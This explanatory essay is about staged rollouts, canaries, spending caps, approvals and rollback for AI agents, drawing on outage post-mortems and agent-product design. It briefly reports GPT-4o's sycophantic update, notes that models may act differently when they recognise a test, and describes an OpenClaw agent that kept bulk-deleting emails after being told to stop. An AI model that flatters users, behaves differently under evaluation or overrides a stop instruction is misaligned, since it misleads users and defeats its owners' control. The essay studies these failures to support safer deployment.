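CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to content that could refer to 21 fields of data when the program supplied only 20. In tests and the first few live updates, the content accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program did not need to read it. Updates on 5 March and between 8 and 24 April worked as expected, and CrowdStrike (2024) cites that record among its reasons for trusting the July update. One of the two new items in that update required a particular value in the 21st field, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing value.

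As at Google, the trigger had been absent until then, but in this case a staged rollout of the update that contained it would have limited the damage. A computer crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of communication between programs, so even a small first group would have revealed the fault quickly. CrowdStrike now releases content in stages, waits after each one to collect data, and lets customers choose when to receive it.

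Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar gap. It released software in stages, starting with its own employees' traffic, but configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that fast configuration changes help the company respond to attackers, but concedes that changes rarely need to be near-instant.

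On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare caused a query to return duplicate rows. These rows enlarged a file that helps Cloudflare recognise automated traffic. The file exceeded its limit of 200 entries, and the software that read it failed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, according to Cloudflare (2025).

Cloudflare was making the permissions change one part of the database at a time. Every five minutes, the query ran on either an updated or unchanged part, and the resulting file went to the entire network. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Because every server used the same file, the gradual rollout did not limit the harm. It also made the cause harder to find.

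The second outage came on 5 December. Engineers were increasing the amount of each web request that Cloudflare's firewall examines, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. They released this change gradually and noticed during the rollout that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change. They turned the tool off through the fast configuration system, which triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the affected customers accounted for about 28% of its web traffic and the outage lasted about 25 minutes. The team had followed its standard procedure for turning off a rule, but had never used that procedure on a rule of that type.

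The first rollout worked, in that it revealed a small problem early, but the attempt to deal with that problem caused the outage. An urgent fix sometimes has to skip the stages, but turning off the testing tool could have waited because the tool had no effect on customers. After the November outage, Cloudflare planned changes that it believed would have helped prevent the second one, but it had not finished them.

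Cloudflare completed the work in spring 2026. A system called Snapstone now releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the network's health and reverses a change automatically if something goes wrong. Where possible, software that receives an unreadable file keeps using the previous one. Some services run separate copies for different groups of customers, and free customers receive updates first. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

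The programme also contributed to another outage on 20 February 2026, when Cloudflare mistakenly withdrew some customers' internet routes (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). The faulty change automated a manual task as part of the same effort to make changes safer, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026).

Agents also depend on many things that can change outside a release, including their instructions, memory, tool descriptions and the documents they look up. If the invoice agent consults the company's accounting guide for every invoice, an edit to the guide affects all 1,000 invoices the next morning. The company could instead give the edited guide to the canary first and keep the old one for the rest.

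An agent's owner has less control over suppliers' changes than over its own. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter for Google's Gemini models caused errors for nearly two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). An agent that used those models could have stopped working even though its owner had changed nothing. Google promised to add mandatory validation checkpoints to its rollouts.

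### A crash that came after the checks

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to customers' applications. On 29 October 2025, it suffered an outage after a staged rollout in which every health check had passed (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*). Each server loaded the new configuration, started using it and reported success. The server then cleaned up the old configuration, and a bug in that clean-up could crash it. By the time the crashes began, the new configuration had reached the whole network.

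The system had also saved the new configuration as "last known good", the version that automated rollback would restore. Each server then had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations from scratch, which took about 4.5 hours.

This case is the closest of these to a delayed agent error. Microsoft's engineers responded mainly by shortening the delay. A server now finishes all processing before it reports success, so a configuration fault should show within ten seconds at each stage. They also added stages and longer waits, which increased the time for a full rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45 minutes.

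An invoice canary that ends after two days has the same weakness, as the delay formula showed. Checking entries the next morning helps in the same way as Microsoft's faster processing. The company should also wait until the soak period ends before treating a version as safe to return to. If it deletes the old version as soon as the canary passes, and mistakes in the new one then turn up at the monthly close, it can't roll back.

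### Early measures that point the wrong way

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well on the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

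The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the effect and started a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours.

The trial used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two responses and patterns of use. People may like a response that agrees with them but regret following its advice weeks later, which none of these measures would record. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, so the trial partly measured something the model had learned to increase. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

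More users in the trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result. A test for sycophancy, or a rule letting expert testers' doubts block a release, might have caught the problem. OpenAI has adopted both. It now treats behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also planned an early phase in which users could choose to try some updates and comment on them.

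The invoice agent could mislead its owner in the same way. If it accepts every delivery date that suppliers propose, they will send fewer questions and may answer a survey more favourably than the clerks' suppliers. The canary would look better than the control group until deliveries arrived at a full warehouse. The company could instead compare how often the agent and the clerks refuse a date.

A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, so good results in staging may not carry over to real use.

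### A flaw in the method or a failure to apply it

The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages were mainly failures to use staged rollout. The faults appeared soon after the change took effect, so a small first stage would probably have revealed them. Both companies responded by extending staged releases to the kinds of update that had bypassed them.

Staging did limit the damage in another Azure Front Door outage, on 9 October 2025. Tiwari and colleagues report that the protection system had blocked some incompatible data until engineers bypassed the system during a manual clean-up. The data then reached only the next stage, and the outage affected about 6% of the service in Europe and 16% in Africa. Three weeks later, the fault that passed every check affected all the applications on the service. Gradual replacement of old software also limited Cloudflare's December outage, because customers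 already moved to the new software were unaffected, although Cloudflare wasn't replacing the software gradually to contain this fault.

Published accounts of outages make staged rollouts look worse than they are, because faults that a canary stops are rarely reported. There can be many such faults. CloudKitchens, for example, blocked 1,100 bad releases in one quarter.

Using staged rollouts more widely wouldn't have prevented every case, however. Google and Microsoft released their changes in stages, and OpenAI ran a trial first, but the results gave them no reason to stop. Whether a bigger or longer canary helps depends on how the fault escapes detection.

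| How the fault gets through | Would a longer canary help? | Would a larger canary help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger is absent | Only if the trigger occurs in that time | Only if the trigger occurs somewhere in the larger group | Create the trigger in staging; check its first real use |
| The fault needs a rare state | Yes | Yes, if the canary lasts long enough to reach the state | Count cases in that state separately |
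| The effect is small | Yes, if someone measures more tasks | Yes, for the same reason | Give both versions the same test tasks |
| The change bypasses the rollout | No | No | Release instructions, data and repairs in stages too |
| The error shows after the checks | Yes | A little | Check sooner; keep an older version |
| The measure is misleading | Only if it shows the later harm | No | Choose another measure; let testers block a release |

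The companies that fixed their rollouts after a crash knew from the crash that something had gone wrong, but an office with an invoice agent may get no such warning. If the agent's errors stay hidden until an audit, the office could release every change in stages, with a control group and a soak period, and still have no sign that one of them was bad.

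## Actions that take effect at once

Once the invoice agent's canary release begins, the agent sends replies to real suppliers and makes payments from a real bank account. Giving it 50 invoices a day instead of 1,000 reduces the number of wrong replies, but suppliers still receive each one. The same limit applies to trades, published price lists and deleted folders, which also take effect at once.

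A company can still hold back an agent's action before it takes effect, or limit the damage one bad decision can do. It can delay a message, have a person release it, require approval, cap the agent's spending, split a large job into batches, or keep deleted files for a while. Each measure has drawbacks and misses some kinds of error.

### A delay or a draft before sending

Gmail's "undo send" holds a message for 5 to 30 seconds, and a rule in desktop Outlook can hold outgoing mail for up to two hours. Thirty seconds is enough for a person who remembers a missing attachment just after clicking send. When an agent sends hundreds of replies a day, nobody is watching each one, so a delay catches errors only if a program or a person checks the messages before they go out. In 30 seconds, a program can compare the recipient's address with the supplier list, look for the promised attachment and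 see whether the agent has already sent the same message, while two hours gives a person time to read a sample. The delay does little harm unless the supplier is waiting for the answer.

A UK transfer through Faster Payments usually arrives within seconds, while one through Bacs, which many companies use for wages and supplier bills, takes three working days. But once the bank has the instruction, the company needs the bank's help to stop it, so it is simpler to keep the instruction in the company's own system until the payment is due.

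UK banks can also delay a transfer on their own initiative. They normally have to deliver it by the end of the next working day. Since October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let them hold it until the end of the fourth working day after the order, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to make enquiries. If a fraudster emails the invoice agent and gets it to change a supplier's bank details, the hold could prevent the loss. A duplicate payment to a genuine supplier doesn't look like fraud, so the bank would have no reason to hold it.

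A buyer of US shares is bound as soon as the order executes. The shares change hands one working day later, but this settlement time is not a holding window.

When an agent writes a draft, the message isn't sent until a person sends it. That person can catch any error visible on the page, such as a price that doesn't match the order, and can correct the draft instead of just rejecting it. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes an example from OpenAI's launch of Dots, its personal agents. An early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved it.

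The main drawback of drafts is the time it takes to read them. At a minute each, reading 1,000 replies a day takes nearly 17 hours, more than two full-time jobs. Drafts also wait until somebody opens them, so an urgent reply may sit in the folder all weekend. And the reader will miss mistakes that depend on something outside the draft, such as the warehouse's calendar.

### A cap on amount or number

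A cap limits how much the agent can spend or how often it can act, whatever its reasons. If the invoice agent can pay out at most £10,000 a day and a fault takes 21 days to detect, the company can lose at most £210,000. That is a lot of money, but the company knows the figure in advance.

Caps catch runaway behaviour, such as an agent paying one bill forty times because the bank's confirmations keep getting lost, but they miss a single duplicate payment of £200. They also delay correct payments on an unusually busy day until somebody raises the limit.

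Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had no working cap when its software went wrong on 1 August 2012, according to the US markets regulator's order against the firm (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new trading programme that day. Knight had installed its code for the programme in stages from 27 July, a few servers at a time. The new code replaced an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly, but the setting switched on Power Peg on the eighth.

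Power Peg split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so now it never stopped. From 212 customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million.

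At first only one server in eight had the fault, a small share like that in a canary release. That didn't help, because nothing limited what a single server could do.

Knight's senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. Before that, its systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Staff had to notice problems themselves using a monitoring tool that didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

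If the $2 million limit had blocked new orders automatically, it would have done so within roughly the first second, because the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which on $2 million would have been $140,000. If the block had taken ten seconds to work, the loss would have been about $1.7 million. These estimates are rough because the trading wasn't steady, and they are probably too high because Knight's own orders were moving prices. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

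A strict limit might have caused trouble on other days, because the account held positions from several sources and ordinary business could have pushed it past $2 million.

A cap also has to measure the right quantity. Knight limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but this did not limit the number of orders. Its limits for some trading groups did not count outstanding orders. The invoice agent's cap should therefore count scheduled payments as well as completed ones, or the agent could schedule a month of overpayments without reaching the cap.

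Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. The SEC noted that this control was missing. The equivalent for the invoice agent is a rule that total payments to a supplier can't exceed the supplier's total bills. Unlike a £10,000 limit, this rule would stop a £200 duplicate payment, provided the agent hasn't also booked the bill twice.

Knight had received a warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test to quote live prices on the Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then changed that system to stop quoting after a single trade, but did not broadly review whether its other systems needed a cap too. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million over the August 2012 losses, in the first case under its rule on such controls.

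### Small batches and recoverable deletion

A cap on the number of actions does little when one action is very large. For example, an email to all of a company's suppliers may be a single tool call. The company can send it in batches and wait between them.

Suppose the agent has 1,000 letters to send to suppliers, all with the same wrong payment date, and it sends 20 first and waits two days. If one supplier in ten would query the date in that time, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 does so, and the company can then correct the other 980 letters before they go out. If only one in a hundred would query it, the chance falls to 18%, and the first batch would need about 300 letters to raise the chance to 95%. Batches therefore work best for mistakes that recipients notice quickly. Each pause also delays the remaining letters by two days, which matters much more for a product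 recall than for a change of address.

Knight would have seen the fault at once if it had used this method, releasing one of the 212 orders and comparing the shares traded with the shares ordered.

If the agent can only move files to a bin, the protection depends on how long the bin keeps them. Gmail and Google Drive keep deleted items for 30 days, and Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, now delays deletions for 48 hours. Two days is plenty of time to notice the loss of a database that the business can't run without. But if the day someone needs a deleted contract is equally likely to be any day in the next year, a 30-day bin will still have it only about 8% of the time. Keeping files longer may conflict with a customer's request to have personal data erased.

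The agent must not be able to empty the bin itself. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, mentions Summer Yue, an AI worker at Meta, whose OpenClaw agent began bulk-deleting her emails in February 2026 and continued after she told it to stop. Lambert argues that limits belong in the software around the model, because a model's behaviour depends on everything else it has learned as well as on any instruction, and it may lose the instruction altogether in a long conversation. Caps and approvals belong there too, because if the invoice agent's £10,000 limit is only written in its instructions, the agent can still exceed it.

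### What personal agents ask before they act

An agent that needs approval prepares an action and waits for a yes or no. Personal agents rely heavily on approval because they use one person's money and act in that person's name.

OpenAI's earlier agents asked for permission before a fairly fixed set of actions. Its browsing agent Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs during a newspaper columnist's test, according to AARP. Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, asked permission before buying anything or sending an email, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*).

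Dots, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, also work between conversations, so the user is often absent when one finds something to do. Reynar reports that a dot's unprompted background research uses read-only tools. If a dot finds that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, it can check the shop's policy but needs the user's approval to start a refund request, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet also need approval and that a new activity view lets users stop or redirect a task.

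OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users choose what the dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. Users can also write Custom Rules, and OpenAI runs a separate check before a dot acts, according to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission settings for the apps that users connect to ChatGPT. On the strictest, ChatGPT asks before it reads anything. The second lets it read freely but not make changes, and the third also lets it take low-risk actions. The fourth allows every supported action without asking. OpenAI labels this setting an elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for individual apps.

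OpenAI lists sending an email, deleting a record, changing security settings and making a purchase among the actions that may need extra review, because an action may affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. The inventory of the invoice agent's tools sorts them in a similar way. ChatGPT may refuse some requests without offering the user a choice. For others, the user can sometimes choose "Always allow", which lets similar actions go ahead without a prompt. That option isn't available for actions that need additional safety review.

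An approval can cover more than the user has in mind. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a user approves a ChatGPT dot's sign-in to a website once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. This approval concerns access, so other checks have to cover what the dot does on the site.

Approval would have stopped the egg purchase, because the price was on the screen. It works less well when the request leaves out the fact that matters. "Pay £200 to Harris Ltd?" looks fine even if the approver's company paid the same bill last week. Adding "You paid them £200 on 3 March" gives the approver a chance to spot the duplicate. However the request is worded, an approver can't catch errors that nobody can see yet, such as booking a hotel that will turn out to be a building site.

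### What stays after a rollback

Knight's engineers tried a rollback while the orders were still going out. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so more incoming orders triggered the old Power Peg code there too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in an incident like this and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. For an agent, the equivalent is to withdraw its access to the bank and the mail server before deciding which version to restore.

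Even a successful rollback doesn't undo the earlier effects. After the orders stopped, Knight still had to get rid of several billion dollars of unwanted positions, which cost it $460 million.

To compensate for a canary's actions, the company first has to find them. Knight's staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions in the account were coming from, because it mixed several sources. The invoice agent should therefore have its own login, so that nobody confuses its entries with the clerks'. For each effect, the log needs everything that a shadow run records about a decision, and also:

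- the reference that the outside system returned, such as a payment or message number
- the earlier state, if the action changed an existing record
- whether the effect has committed, and any correction somebody has already made

Suppose a poor scan makes a £180 bill look like one for £480. The agent books £480, pays it, and writes to the supplier to confirm the amount.

| Effect | What the company can do | What remains |
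|---|---|---|
| Ledger entry | Reverse the £480 entry and book £180 | All the entries stay visible, and reports already sent out are still wrong |
| Payment | Cancel it if the bank hasn't made it; otherwise ask for £300 back or deduct it from the next bill | The supplier may be slow, refuse or go out of business |
| Letter | Send a correction | The supplier has read the first letter and may have acted on it |

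The ledger is the easiest to fix because the company controls it. Recovering the payment needs the supplier's cooperation. The letter can't be recalled, though the correction can also ask for the £300.

The company should begin with payments the bank hasn't yet made, since cancelling them costs almost nothing. It should also record each correction immediately. Otherwise one accountant may ask for a refund while another deducts the same £300 from the next bill, and the company then owes the supplier money.

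Good records also shorten the search. Checking all 1,050 invoices from a 21-day canary takes over 52 hours at three minutes each. If only 60 of them are logged as scans, checking those takes three hours. The accountant should still sample the rest, in case scans weren't the only problem.

### Whether the checks cancel the benefit

When OpenAI introduced Operator, Futurism objected that asking for confirmation before important tasks undermined the idea of an agent that acts on the user's behalf. If the user has to check for mistakes, the agent saves less work than it seems to. The same objection applies to a company whose clerks spend all day reading an agent's drafts.

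The usual reply is that only a few actions need approval. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an agent that makes 1,000 calls has to stop for approval about eight times. This is a good answer for a coding agent, because most of its edits can wait on a branch, but a weaker one for the invoice agent, which ends every job with an email and would need 1,000 approvals a day.

The company can narrow the rule to replies that commit it to something. An acknowledgement can go out at once, while a reply that agrees to a date or a price waits for a person. If one reply in 20 makes such a commitment, someone reads 50 a day, which takes less than an hour. A program has to sort the replies, and if it misses one in ten of those that make a commitment, five a day go out unread. The reviewer will probably read the 50 more carefully than they would have read all 1,000, since a person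 who approves hundreds of harmless messages in a row is likely to stop reading them.

Some of the other measures take nobody's time until something goes wrong. A payment that isn't due for 30 days can wait without harm, and neither a bin nor a spending cap slows the agent on an ordinary day. The objection is strongest where the agent is used for its speed. A trading agent that waits for a person to approve each order will often miss the price, so its owner has to rely mainly on automatic checks and a cap that actually blocks orders.
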